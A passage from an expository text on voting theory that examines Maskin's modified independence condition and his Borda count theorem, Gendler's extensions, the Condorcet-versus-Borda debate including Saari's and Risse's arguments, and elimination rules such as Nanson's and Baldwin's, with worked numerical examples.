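| Before | x-z-y | y-x-z | 245 | 210 | 145 |
| After | x-y-z | y-x-z | 245 | 255 | 100 |

The 45 voters prefer x to y throughout. They only move z from second place to last, which gives y 45 more points and puts it ahead of x.

### Why IIA is attractive

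Maskin thinks the best reason for IIA is that it prevents spoilers, candidates who make a similar candidate lose by taking away some of that candidate's votes. He illustrates this with an invented profile based on the Republican primaries of 2016:

| Voters | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump-Kasich-Rubio | Trump-Kasich-Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio-Kasich-Trump | Kasich-Trump-Rubio |
| 35% | Kasich-Trump-Rubio | Kasich-Trump-Rubio |

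Under plurality, Trump wins in Profile 1 with 40%, although 60% of the voters prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first places that would otherwise go to Kasich. In Profile 2 the middle group ranks Rubio last, and Kasich wins with 60%. Almost any rule would put Kasich above Trump in Profile 2. Every voter ranks the two in the same order in both profiles, so any rule that does so and satisfies IIA must also put Kasich above Trump in Profile 1.

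Very few rules satisfy IIA. Majority rule does, because its comparison of x and y depends only on how voters rank those two. But it violates unrestricted domain, because majority preferences can form a cycle, which is not a ranking.

Maskin agrees that a rule should prevent spoilers but argues that IIA is stronger than it needs to be for that purpose. In the example with x, y and z, nobody ranks z first, so z cannot be splitting y's first-place votes. He also argues that z's position on a ballot is useful evidence of how strongly the voter prefers x to y, and IIA forbids a rule from using it.

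### How a ranking can reveal intensity

Suppose an outsider sees a voter's ranking of three candidates but not the utilities behind it. The voter's utilities are 10, 6 and 0, and before seeing the ranking, the outsider considers every way of matching these numbers to the candidates equally likely. This assumption is called *exchangeability*, which means that swapping the candidates' names does not change the probability of any combination of utilities.

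Now the outsider learns that the voter ranks x above y. If z is between them, x must have 10 and y must have 0, so the gap is 10. If z is below both, the gap is 4, and if z is above both, it is 6. The same holds for any three different utilities, because the gap between the highest and the lowest is always the largest. So on average, a voter who ranks z between x and y has a stronger preference between them than one who ranks z above or below both.

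This assumes much less than Laplace's argument for equal steps, which required a uniform distribution. With three candidates, it even gives Borda's proportions. The two smaller gaps add up to the largest one (4 + 6 = 10), and z is equally likely to be above both candidates or below both. The average gap with z outside is therefore half the gap with z in between. This matches the Borda count, which gives x a lead of 1 point when z is outside and 2 points when z is in between.

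The exact proportions do not carry over to four candidates. If the utilities are 9, 2, 1 and 0, the average gap between two candidates is 3 with nobody between them, 5 with one candidate between them and 9 with two. The Borda count would treat these gaps as 3, 6 and 9.

Like Laplace's assumption, exchangeability is easier to defend before anyone knows who the candidates are. Maskin points out that a society usually chooses its voting rule at that stage, when it has no reason to expect any particular candidate to have unusual utilities. This does not make the inference reliable in a particular election.

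Maskin argues against collecting utilities directly because we can check a claimed ranking by offering the person a choice, but we know of no experiment that measures how strong a preference is. Choices between lotteries reveal attitudes to risk, not strength of preference. Voters who report utilities also have a reason to exaggerate, even when there are only two candidates.

### The modified condition

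Maskin's replacement is *modified independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or MIIA. Take two profiles and two candidates, x and y. Suppose that each voter

1. orders x and y the same way in both profiles, and
2. ranks the same number of candidates between x and y in both profiles.

Then the order of x and y in the result must also be the same in both. With only the first requirement, this would be IIA.

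The Borda count satisfies MIIA because a ballot with k candidates between x and y always gives the higher of the two k+1 more points than the other. If every ballot keeps the same order of x and y and the same number of candidates between them, the difference between their total scores cannot change. MIIA does not apply to the example with x, y and z, because z moves out from between x and y on 45 ballots.

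MIIA does apply to Kasich and Trump because no voter in either profile ranks Rubio between them, even though the middle group moves him from first place to last. Plurality violates MIIA because it puts Trump ahead in Profile 1 and Kasich ahead in Profile 2. The Borda count gives Kasich a 20-point lead in each, 235 to 215 in Profile 1 and 260 to 240 in Profile 2.

Instant-runoff voting violates MIIA too. Suppose the second group has 35% of the voters and the third has 25%. In Profile 1, Kasich has the fewest first places and drops out, and Trump then beats Rubio. In Profile 2, Kasich wins immediately with 60% of first places.

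### Maskin's theorem

By the theorem, the Borda count is the only social welfare function that satisfies the seven conditions below. The list omits Arrow's Pareto condition and nondictatorship because they follow from these seven. With three candidates, none of the seven is redundant, and the last column gives a rule that violates only the condition in that row.

| Condition | Requirement | Rule that violates only this condition |
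|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule ranks the candidates for every profile | Majority rule |
| MIIA | As above | Instant-runoff voting |
| Anonymity | If voters exchange ballots, the result stays the same | A Borda count that gives some voters extra weight |
| Neutrality | If we rename the candidates, the result changes in the same way | A Borda count with bonus points for one candidate |
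| Positive responsiveness | If some voters switch from preferring y to preferring x, x does not fall relative to y, and a tie between them becomes a win for x | A tie among all candidates in every election |
| Ranking consistency | If separate electorates all produce the same ranking without ties, its top candidate is also top when they merge | A rule by Gabriel Gendler, described below |
| Continuity | If x is ahead of or level with y throughout a sequence of profiles, the same is true at the limit | A Borda count that breaks certain ties |

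Maskin also assumes a *continuum* of voters, so any fraction of the electorate, however small, can cast any ranking. A profile is then the share of voters who cast each ranking.

As we saw earlier, instant-runoff voting can make a candidate lose because voters moved it up. It still satisfies Maskin's positive responsiveness condition because he requires this only for profiles in which everyone ranks either x or y first. MIIA then extends positive responsiveness to all other profiles.

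Ranking consistency is much weaker than Young's consistency axiom, which applies whenever two electorates have a winner in common. Instant-runoff voting satisfies ranking consistency, and so do several Condorcet methods, including Copeland's rule and Kemeny's. Supporters of those methods can answer Young's theorem by rejecting his consistency axiom. They can't answer Maskin's theorem the same way, and have to explain what is wrong with MIIA.

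### The proof for a majority cycle

The central idea is easiest to see if voters can cast only the three ballots A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B.

Suppose first that a third of the voters cast each of the three ballots. As in Young's proof, we can rename A as B, B as C and C as A. This changes which voters cast which ballot, but not how many cast each one, so by anonymity the result stays the same. If the rule put A above B, neutrality would also require B above C and C above A, which is impossible in a ranking. The same contradiction arises if B is above A, so A and B must tie.

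Under MIIA, voters can switch between A-B-C and C-A-B ballots without affecting the order of A and B in the result, because A is immediately above B on both. A and B therefore tie whenever exactly a third of the voters cast B-C-A, however the others divide between those two ballots.

Positive responsiveness then implies that A finishes above B if fewer than a third of the voters cast B-C-A, and that B finishes above A if more than a third do.

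This is exactly what the Borda count does. Let p be the share of voters who cast B-C-A. Each of them takes 2 points from A's lead over B, and each of the others adds 1, so the average lead per voter is

(1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p.

This is positive when p is below a third and negative when it is above. In the earlier election with three A-B-C ballots and two B-C-A ballots, p was 0.4, and B beat A by 7 points to 6. Renaming the candidates gives the same result for the other two pairs. The proof for these ballots uses neither ranking consistency nor continuity.

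On these three ballots, the order of A and B also determines how many candidates are between them, so MIIA and IIA are equivalent and the Borda count satisfies IIA. Once all six rankings are allowed, IIA leads to a contradiction. If half the voters cast A-B-C and half cast B-A-C, A and B must tie by symmetry, and by IIA they must tie in every profile where half the voters prefer A to B. A and B also tie in the cycle, where two thirds prefer A to B, so by IIA they must tie in every profile with that split. But positive responsiveness requires A to move ahead when its support rises from half to two thirds.

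MIIA avoids this contradiction because the tie at two thirds applies only when the preferences have the right strengths. In the cycle, the one third of voters who prefer B to A all rank C between the two, while none of the two thirds who prefer A to B do.

### The proof for all ballots

For the general case, Maskin shows that any profile in which A and B have equal Borda scores is a mixture of smaller profiles in which symmetry forces a tie. Take these 12 ballots, which give every candidate 12 points on the 2, 1, 0 scale:

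- 3 A-C-B
- 5 B-C-A
- 2 A-B-C
- 2 C-A-B

We can divide the ballots into two groups. The first has two ballots each of A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, so A and B tie by the argument above. The second has three A-C-B and three B-C-A ballots. If we swap the names A and B, this group does not change, so A and B tie here too.

The remaining step is to show that A and B tie when the groups merge. Ranking consistency applies only when the groups have identical rankings without ties, so Maskin changes a small share of the ballots in each group to make both produce the ranking A-B-C. By ranking consistency, A is then top in the merged electorate. A similar change in the other direction makes B top. As the changes shrink to zero, continuity implies that A and B tie.

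Without continuity, a rule could follow the Borda count everywhere except at a profile like this one, where it would break the tie.

Suppose A has a higher Borda score than B, but some rule puts B ahead or declares a tie. Let A's supporters gradually switch to B until the two Borda scores are equal. By positive responsiveness, the rule must now put B strictly ahead, but we have just shown that it must declare a tie. So the rule always agrees with the Borda count. This step needs the continuum of voters, because in a finite electorate B's score might pass A's without ever equaling it. Maskin extends the proof to larger numbers of candidates by induction.

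### How many of the conditions are necessary?

Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs a rule for three candidates that satisfies MIIA and the basic conditions but is not the Borda count. The six possible rankings form two cycles, one containing A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and the other containing A-C-B, C-B-A and B-A-C. Gendler's rule multiplies the Borda points on each ballot by 2 plus the share of voters whose ballots belong to the same cycle, so ballots from the more popular cycle count for more.

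This satisfies MIIA because we can tell which cycle a ballot belongs to from the order of A and B and the number of candidates between them. If A is immediately above B, for example, the ballot is A-B-C or C-A-B, and both are in the first cycle.

Gendler gives an example with 31 voters. One set of ballots that fits it is 19 A-B-C, 8 B-C-A and 4 B-A-C. The first cycle, which includes A-B-C and B-C-A, has 27 voters, so its multiplier is 2 + 27/31, or about 2.87. The multiplier for the second cycle is 2 + 4/31, or about 2.13.

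| | Points from first cycle | Points from second cycle | Borda score | Gendler's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 4 | 42 | 117.6 |
| B | 35 | 8 | 43 | 117.5 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 8 | 23.0 |

B wins the Borda count, but A wins under Gendler's rule. When two electorates merge, the shares of the two cycles and the multipliers change, so the rule can violate ranking consistency. Maskin cites a version with 6 in place of 2 to show that his theorem needs ranking consistency. Few people would want to use such a rule, but it shows that the Borda count is not the only rule that satisfies MIIA and the basic conditions when there are three candidates.

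Gendler (2025), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proves that with four or more candidates, only the Borda count satisfies unrestricted domain, MIIA, anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto condition. The theorem does not require ranking consistency or continuity, and it holds for both finite and infinite electorates.

One reason is that the trick with the two cycles no longer works. A ballot with one candidate between A and B might be A-C-B-D or A-D-B-C, and these put A, B and C in different cycles. A fourth candidate also creates new symmetrical profiles. Consider these three ballots:

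- A-D-C-B
- C-D-B-A
- B-D-A-C

One voter ranks A three places above B, another ranks B one place above A, and the third ranks B two places above A. The comparisons of B with C and of C with A follow the same pattern. Under MIIA, anonymity and neutrality, all three comparisons must have the same outcome, and since the candidates cannot beat each other in a circle, they tie. A preference of three places therefore cancels opposing preferences of one and two places. Gendler combines many such ties to show that only the Borda scores can affect the outcome.

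Maskin asked whether his theorem needs a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, show that it does not. They replace continuity with a new axiom, under which the result must not be too sensitive to small changes in voters' preferences. Gendler's example with 31 voters shows why the three-candidate case needs a further condition of this sort.

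Anonymity matters too. Gendler (2024), in *Condorcet cycle elections with influential voting blocs*, again considers the three ballots of a majority cycle but lets voters have different roles, as they do when a country is divided into constituencies of equal size. Rules other than the Borda count are then possible, but only if the number of voters is not a multiple of three, and even those rules are very close to it.

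### Does MIIA assume equal steps?

Suppose a scoring rule for three candidates awards 1, s and 0 points. An A-B-C ballot puts A ahead of B by 1 − s, and a C-A-B ballot puts A ahead of B by s. MIIA treats the two ballots as equivalent for comparing A with B, so s must be ½. Among scoring rules, MIIA therefore requires equal steps between ranks, as Young's cancellation axiom does.

Maskin's defence is that an outsider who knows nothing about the distribution of utilities cannot tell which ballot shows the stronger preference. This is a more careful version of Borda's argument from ignorance, and like Laplace's, it is no longer persuasive when we know the distribution is lopsided. Under MIIA, the rule cannot use such knowledge.

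The argument about intensity also applies to only one voter at a time. It provides no way to weigh one person's strong preference against another's weak one, which the Borda count does whenever it lets two one-place preferences cancel a two-place preference. Maskin acknowledges that none of his axioms addresses such comparisons directly, but they follow from the axioms in combination. In the cycle proof, symmetry makes two voters who rank A immediately above B balance one voter who ranks B two places above A, without any measurement of how strongly the three feel.

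### Weak candidates and spoilers

In the example with x, y and z, every voter prefers x to z, and 55% prefer y to x. Yet x wins if the other 45% rank z second and loses if they rank z last. Critics say IIA should prevent this, since a candidate with no chance of winning decides the election. Maskin replies that even a weak candidate like z can provide useful evidence about how strongly the 45% prefer x to y. The quality of that evidence depends on how z became a candidate. If x's party nominated z because its supporters would rank z just below x, we learn little from z's position about what they think of y.

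Marginal Revolution drew a stronger conclusion from the theorem, that the Borda count is the only voting system that both measures intensity and avoids defects such as spoilers. This is true only if "spoiler" has Maskin's narrow meaning. He says A spoils the election for B if B beats C when everyone ranks A last, but C beats B when some voters move A to first place. A is not between B and C before or after the move, so MIIA rules out any effect on their order.

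A candidate who moves into the middle of some voters' rankings can still change the result. Maskin treats a candidate who does not run as one whom everybody ranks last. In the second row of the table with x, y and z, everyone ranks z last and y wins. In the first row, 45% of the voters rank z second and x wins. So under Maskin's convention, y loses because z runs.

Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, answers that no voter ranks z above both x and y, so the spoiler argument for IIA does not apply. This distinction is reasonable if the complaint about spoilers is that they split a rival's first-place votes. But the Borda count does not satisfy voters who simply want the result between two leading candidates to be the same whether or not a third one runs.

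### Strategic ballots

Inferring intensity from ranks also assumes that voters rank sincerely. Suppose the 45% sincerely rank the candidates x-y-z. If they vote that way, y wins by 255 to 245. If they pretend to prefer z to y, x wins by 245 to 210. Their false ballots are identical to those of voters who really do rank z between x and y, so an outsider using Maskin's argument would conclude that they strongly preferred x to y.

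Maskin admits that voters sometimes have a reason to misreport their rankings, but he replies that rules based on reported utilities are open to much more misrepresentation. This supports the Borda count against those rules but not against majority rule, which does not infer intensity. Maskin also cites a 2006 result by Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi that, with three candidates, the rankings in a majority cycle are essentially the only set of ballots on which voters can never gain by misreporting under the Borda count. In the example, the 45% gain by casting x-z-y, which is not in the same cycle as x-y-z.

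## Should a candidate who beats every rival be able to lose?

Young's and Maskin's theorems both lead to a rule that can reject a Condorcet winner. For Condorcet, this was a decisive objection to Borda's method. His best-known example has 81 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 29 | B | A | C |
| 10 | B | C | A |
| 10 | C | A | B |
| 1 | C | B | A |

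A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B wins the Borda count with 109 points, against 101 for A and 33 for C.

Changing the points does not help A. If the three places earn 1, s and 0, the totals are:

- A: 31 + 39s
- B: 39 + 31s

B's lead is 8(1 − s), which is positive whenever a first place earns more points than a second place. Both candidates are last on 11 ballots, but B has 39 first places to A's 31. Anyone who looks only at how often each candidate finishes in each place has no reason to prefer A.

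*Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (Saari, 1999) gives an election in which A does even worse. The ballots are 33 A-B-C, 25 B-A-C, 14 B-C-A, 25 C-A-B and 17 C-B-A. A beats each rival by 58 to 56. But if first, second and third places earn 1, s and 0 points, A scores 33 + 50s and B scores 39 + 50s, so B finishes ahead of A for every value of s. C wins under plurality.

A's majorities in these examples are tiny, but A can also lose with larger ones. *A 100-voter Condorcet election example* (Smith, 2014) has 35 ballots ranking the candidates A-B-C, 21 each for B-A-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and one each for A-C-B and C-B-A. A beats both rivals by 57 to 43 but loses the Borda count to B by 120 points to 114.

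### When a majority's first choice loses

As Borda's threshold showed, the Borda count can even reject a candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first. In an example from LibreTexts' *Majority Criterion*, seven of 13 voters rank the candidates C-B-A, four rank them B-A-C and two rank them B-C-A. C has a majority of first places, but B wins by 19 points to 16.

Textbooks say that a rule violates the *majority criterion* if it can reject a candidate whom a majority ranks first. As Barnett reports, Condorcet noted that pairwise comparison satisfies this criterion as well as his own. A majority's first choice beats every rival head to head, so every Condorcet method elects it.

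Most scoring rules have the same problem. Suppose a share p of the voters cast A-B-C and everyone else casts B-C-A. With points 1, s and 0, A averages p points per voter and B averages 1 − p + ps. B therefore wins whenever

p < 1/(2 − s).

With three candidates, the Borda count guarantees a candidate victory only if more than ⅔ of voters rank that candidate first, a threshold Borda found in his memoir. The threshold is above one half for every scoring rule that gives second place more points than last, so plurality is the only scoring rule for three candidates that always elects a majority's first choice. With ten candidates, the threshold for the Borda count is nine tenths. For example, if 89 of 100 voters rank A first and B second, while the other 11 rank B first and A last, B wins by 811 points to 801.

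Supporters of the Borda count can defend the 13-voter result by pointing to B's broad support: every voter ranks B first or second, while four rank C last. Math in Society's *What’s Wrong with Borda Count?* similarly describes an election in which Seattle, the first choice of 51%, loses to Tacoma, which is probably the best compromise. Supporters need a different argument for Condorcet's 81 voters, because A and B have the same number of last places.

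### Saari's reply

Saari argues that Condorcet's example supports the Borda count. The 81 ballots contain ten copies of the cycle A-B-C, B-C-A, C-A-B and one copy of the opposite cycle, A-C-B, C-B-A, B-A-C. In each cycle, every candidate is first once, second once and last once. Saari therefore regards each cycle as a tie that should not affect the result. Removing these 33 ballots leaves 20 A-B-C and 28 B-A-C ballots. B beats A by 28 to 20 and C by 48 to 0 on the remaining ballots, so B is their Condorcet winner.

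The argument rests on a general theorem about elections with three candidates. Saari splits every profile into four parts, which can contain fractional or negative numbers of voters:

| Part | Effect on pairwise votes | Effect on scoring rules |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel: equal numbers of all six rankings | Complete tie | Complete tie |
| Basic | A consistent ranking | The same ranking under every rule |
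| Condorcet: a cycle | A majority cycle | None |
| Reversal: combinations of opposite ballots | None | Changes every rule except the Borda count |

The Borda ranking depends only on the Basic part. Every conflict between the Borda count and pairwise majorities therefore comes from the Condorcet part. For the 81 ballots, the split of the margins is the same one that we used in the proof of Young's theorem:

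| Contest | Margin | Part from the Borda scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −5⅓ | 6⅓ |
| B over C | 57 | 50⅔ | 6⅓ |
| C over A | −39 | −45⅓ | 6⅓ |

The cycle is just strong enough to reverse B's lead over A, but much too weak to reverse A's lead over C. Saari proves that the runner-up in a three-candidate Borda count can be the Condorcet winner only when this happens.

Saari also argues that majority votes lose the information that voters have consistent rankings. Suppose three voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 2 to 1. They may have voted A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. But one might have voted A-B-C, another C-B-A, and the third might irrationally prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The first two ballots cancel out, so a cyclic result would fairly reflect the third voter's opinion. Five combinations of three voters produce these counts, and four of them include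 at least one voter with cyclic preferences. Saari concludes that majority voting treats the rational voters in a cycle as if they were irrational.

This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the Borda count can be calculated from the same pairwise counts and so does not recover the lost information either. Its possible advantage is that it declares a tie in all five cases.

### Why Risse rejects the cancellation

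In *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* (2005), the philosopher Mathias Risse accepts that two opposite ballots cancel out, because removing A-B-C and C-B-A takes one vote from each side of every pairwise contest. But removing the cycle A-B-C, B-C-A, C-A-B takes away two votes for A over B and only one for B over A.

Saari's argument removes 33 of Condorcet's ballots, of which 21 rank A over B and 12 rank B over A. Removing them turns a 41–40 victory for A into a 28–20 victory for B. Someone who thinks the voters' preferences between A and B should settle that contest has no reason to discard these ballots.

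Risse concludes that Saari's principle favors one view of what an election is for. It is attractive if the purpose is to measure each candidate's standing across all the rankings, as the Borda count does, but unattractive if the purpose is to find the ranking that the pairwise votes support best.

Risse also rejects the argument about irrational voters. He says the Borda count requires rankings, so a defender of Condorcet may also assume that voters have them. Saari (2006) points out in *Which is better* that the pairwise form of the Borda count works with cyclic preferences, which cancel to leave a tie. He is right, as Nitzan and Rubinstein's theorem also shows, but this doesn't settle the dispute over Condorcet's example, where every voter has a consistent ranking.

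Cancellation is harder to accept when the ballots contain no complete cycle. The 13 ballots from LibreTexts contain no cycle and no pair of opposite ballots, so there is nothing to remove. To apply Saari's principle, we must add three imaginary A-C-B voters and three imaginary B-C-A voters, who cancel each other out. We can then remove three copies of the cycle C-B-A, B-A-C, A-C-B. This leaves four C-B-A ballots, five B-C-A and one B-A-C, so B beats C by 6 to 4. The steps are valid for anyone who accepts both kinds of cancellation in general, but few supporters of majority rule will think they explain why seven voters out of 13 should lose.

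Risse thinks that both approaches are reasonable and that neither side can refute the other. On cancellation, at least, this seems right. Saari shows precisely where the two methods differ, but calling the cycle a tie already assumes that A's advantage over B within it should not count. Condorcet's supporters, in turn, have to give up consistency, because they also call the cycle a tie when it stands alone but let it change the winner when it is combined with other ballots.

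### What does a majority deserve?

Barberà and Bossert (2025), in *A Characterization of Black’s Voting Rule*, describe the dispute as still active. Condorcet's principle requires a candidate who beats all others to be the only winner, while under Borda's principle that candidate can lose to one with more total support.

They also separate the Borda comparison of two candidates into two parts. For each candidate, we count the voters who prefer it to the other, then add the number of candidates whom those voters place between the two. In Condorcet's example:

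- A over B: 41 voters + 1 candidate in between = 42
- B over A: 40 voters + 10 candidates in between = 50

B leads the Borda count by 8 because ten of B's supporters put C between B and A, while only one of A's supporters does. If every voter ranked A and B next to each other, the two principles would agree. The question is therefore whether a B-C-A voter should have twice as much influence on the choice between A and B as a B-A-C voter.

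The case against letting A lose starts from the idea that voters are equal, so each should have one vote on whether A or B takes office. If B is elected, 41 of the 81 voters would rather have A, but if A is elected, no majority would rather have anyone else. Risse mentions a related argument, that majority rule lets as many people as possible exercise self-determination.

The argument for letting A lose is that the ten voters ranked A below both B and C, which may indicate a stronger objection to A. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Risse quotes, called the Borda count a rough way to weigh preferences. He therefore expected new candidates to change the result, and he thought that anyone who calls this a fatal defect is in effect arguing that majorities should decide.

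Supporters often connect this to the protection of minorities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a majority may weakly favour a proposal that a sizeable minority strongly opposes. Requiring a larger majority can protect the minority, but it may also give a few people too much power, as when a unanimity rule lets one voter block any proposal.

If more than half of the voters rank A first and X last, X always finishes behind A under the Borda count. With m candidates, each of these voters gives A a lead of m−1 points over X, and each of the other voters can offset at most that much. The minority therefore cannot elect the candidate this majority likes least, but it can elect the one the majority ranks next to last. If 51 voters cast A-B-Y-X and 49 cast Y-X-B-A, Y wins with 198 points to A's 153. With only two candidates, the Borda count is the same as majority rule, so it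 gives a minority no extra protection.

Nitzan and Nitzan try to measure what each side sacrifices. Suppose a majority prefers A to B, but B has the higher Borda score. The cost of majority rule is B's lead in points divided by B's total. The cost of the Borda count is A's lead in votes divided by the number of voters who prefer A. Applying these measures to three of the elections above gives:

| Election | Cost of majority rule | Cost of the Borda count |
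|---|---|---|
| 81 voters | 8/109, or 7% | 1/41, or 2% |
| 100 voters | 6/120, or 5% | 14/57, or 25% |
| 13 voters (C against B) | 3/19, or 16% | 1/7, or 14% |

On this test, the Borda count does better in Condorcet's own example, where the majority is a single vote, and much worse when the majority is 57 to 43. Nitzan and Nitzan find in favour of majority rule overall by averaging over possible profiles.

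However, a weakness of the first measure is that adding a constant to the points for every place changes B's total but not the Borda ranking. With 3, 2 and 1 points, the loss from majority rule in the 13-voter election falls from 16% to 9%, which is smaller than the loss from the Borda count. An earlier paper by Baharad and Nitzan, *Condorcet vs. Borda in light of a dual majoritarian approach* (2011), makes the choice between the rules depend on a subjective weight for the two problems. A subjective weight is probably unavoidable, because votes and Borda points have no common unit.

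### Black's rule and Kemeny's rule

One compromise, proposed by the economist Duncan Black in 1958, is to elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. *Black's rule* elects A in all the elections with 81, 100 or 114 voters, and C in the election with 13 voters.

Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, call this "somewhat ad hoc". They would rather start from desirable properties and ask which rules have them. Their answer is Kemeny's rule, which, as we saw earlier, chooses the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences. For Condorcet's ballots, the two best rankings are:

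- A-B-C: 41 + 60 + 69 = 170
- B-A-C: 40 + 69 + 60 = 169

Young and Levenglick show that this rule is essentially the only one that satisfies neutrality, consistency for whole rankings and a version of Condorcet's principle. The consistency has to apply to whole rankings because Condorcet methods cannot be consistent in choosing winners, as the two-district election showed.

Saari objects that under Kemeny's rule one extra voter among 17,001 can move a candidate from first place to last. Risse replies that one vote can always decide the outcome under majority rule, and that a rule that chooses between whole rankings will sometimes jump from one to another.

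Barberà and Bossert answer the charge that Black's rule is ad hoc by giving it what they believe is its first axiomatic foundation. Their main axiom applies to two candidates when all the voters who rank someone between them agree on which is better. Each of the two gets one point for every voter who prefers them, plus one for every candidate that voter ranks in between, and the rule must compare the totals, as in the calculation for A and B above. Other axioms extend this to all profiles without a Condorcet winner. The main axiom looks natural when few candidates are in between, but it counts one candidate in between as equal to one voter, so anyone who doubts that the steps between ranks should be equal will doubt the axiom too.

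### Eliminating candidates by Borda score

Another approach uses Borda scores to eliminate candidates instead of choosing the winner directly. Edward Nanson proposed one version in 1882 and Joseph Baldwin another in 1926. Both work in rounds:

1. Calculate the Borda scores of the remaining candidates. If they are all equal, stop and declare a tie.
2. Under *Nanson's rule*, eliminate every candidate whose score is at or below the average. Under *Baldwin's rule*, eliminate only the candidate with the lowest score, or all of them if several tie for lowest.
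3. Delete the eliminated candidates from the ballots, move the others up, and repeat until one candidate is left.

In Condorcet's example the average score is 81, so both rules eliminate C, who has 33. A then beats B 41 to 40, although B had the higher score in the first round.

Both rules always elect a Condorcet winner. Such a candidate beats everyone who remains in each round, so its score is above average, and therefore never the lowest, while it still has a rival. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) credits Smith's 1973 paper with the result that among scoring rules, only the Borda count gives this guarantee when used for elimination. Instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, can drop the Condorcet winner in the first round, as it did with Wine in the drinks election.

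When there is no Condorcet winner, the two rules can disagree. Suppose three voters cast B-C-A-D, two cast D-C-A-B and two cast A-B-D-C. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

| Round | Nanson's rule | Baldwin's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 11, B 13, C 10, D 8; the average is 10.5, so C and D go | The same scores; only D goes |
| 2 | A beats B by 4 to 3 and wins | A 6, B 8, C 7; A goes |
| 3 | – | B beats C by 5 to 2 and wins |

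Goto and Nakada consider all rules that eliminate candidates by Borda score and always remove the lowest scorer. They show that such a rule always elects the Condorcet winner if and only if it never eliminates a candidate with an above-average score. Within this limit, Baldwin's rule removes as few candidates as possible, and Nanson's removes as many as possible.

The limit is necessary because any candidate with an above-average score could be the Condorcet winner in another election with proportional scores. For example, the ballots A-B-C, A-B-C and B-C-A give A and B 4 points each and C 1 point. The ballots A-C-B, B-A-C and B-A-C give the same scores, but A is the Condorcet winner in the first election and B in the second. A rule that uses only Borda scores therefore cannot eliminate either candidate without risking the removal of the Condorcet winner.

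### What elimination gives up

Like all Condorcet methods, these rules violate consistency. In an example from Goto and Nakada, three voters rank the candidates A-B-C, two rank them B-C-A and one ranks them C-A-B. C has the lowest Borda score and is eliminated, and A then beats B by 4 to 2. Another 12 voters, four each for B-A-C, C-B-A and A-C-B, produce a complete tie on their own. When the two groups are combined, C is still eliminated first, but B then beats A by 10 to 8.

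The 12 new ballots form four copies of a cycle. They do not affect the order of the Borda scores while all three candidates remain, but they favour B over A by 8 to 4, which matters once C is removed. Saari wants to cancel the preferences on these ballots, while Risse wants to keep them.

Elimination can also violate monotonicity, which the Borda count satisfies. Consider 11 voters under Baldwin's rule:

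| Voters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A-B-C | A-B-C |
| 2 | B-A-C | A-B-C |
| 4 | C-A-B | C-A-B |
| 2 | B-C-A | B-C-A |

The scores are initially A 12, B 11 and C 10. C is eliminated, and A beats B by 7 to 4. Then two voters move A from second place to first, which changes the scores to A 14, B 9 and C 10. Now B is eliminated and C beats A by 6 to 5, so the extra support has made A lose. Under the ordinary Borda count, A wins both times.

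Nanson's rule elects A both times here, but it can fail in the same way with four candidates. Suppose three voters rank the candidates D-A-B-C, two B-C-A-D, two C-A-B-D, one B-A-C-D and one C-D-A-B. A wins, but if the B-A-C-D voter moves A to first place, B's score falls below the average in the first round. B and D are then eliminated, and C beats A by 5 to 4.

### Axioms for Nanson's and Baldwin's rules

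Goto and Nakada adapt Young's axioms to elimination. They keep neutrality and cancellation but apply consistency only to the current round. For example, if two electorates would both eliminate a candidate now, the merged electorate must too. They also weaken faithfulness, so a lone voter's favourite only has to survive the first round. A fifth axiom requires the rule to rank the survivors as if the eliminated candidates had never stood.

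Any rule that satisfies these five axioms must eliminate candidates by Borda score and never remove anyone whose score is above average. It therefore always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists, although none of the axioms refers to Condorcet winners. Freeman and colleagues' earlier characterisation of Baldwin's rule included Condorcet's principle as an axiom. The new theorem shows how much of Young's case for the Borda count still holds if we require consistency in each elimination instead of in the final result. One can still object that cancellation treats all steps between ranks as equal.

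One stronger axiom singles out Baldwin's rule. It requires that if two electorates would both eliminate some of the same candidates, the merged electorate must eliminate exactly those candidates. *Note on an Axiomatization of the Baldwin Rule* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) gives a simpler proof that this axiom singles out the rule, using averages over different ways of renaming the candidates instead of linear algebra.

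For Nanson's rule, the extra axiom requires eliminating any candidate who ties with every rival. Goto and Nakada also characterise a *strict Nanson rule*, which keeps such a candidate because it eliminates only candidates below the average. If a candidate wins at least one pairwise contest and ties all the others, Baldwin's rule and the strict Nanson rule always place that candidate first, possibly in a tie, while Nanson's original rule can eliminate them.

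## How accurate is the Borda count when ballots contain errors?

The dispute about Condorcet winners takes every ballot at face value. But voters can misjudge the candidates or mark the wrong box, and a rule that works on perfect ballots may do badly on imperfect ones. As we saw at the start, "robust" has several meanings:

- *Accuracy*: if one candidate really is the best, the rule usually finds that candidate even though voters judge imperfectly.
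- *Stability*: if a few ballots change, the winner usually stays the same.
- *Breadth*: the rule gives good results under many different assumptions about voters' preferences.
- *Resistance to strategy*: voters gain little by misreporting their preferences.

Strategy needs separate treatment, because strategic voters choose their false rankings for maximum effect, while honest mistakes fall more or less at random.

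### Condorcet's model of mistakes

Condorcet thought of an election as something like a jury trial. Suppose the candidates have a true order of merit that nobody can observe. Each voter compares every pair of candidates and independently gets each comparison right with probability p > ½. If a voter's answers form a cycle, the voter starts again, so every ballot is a ranking.

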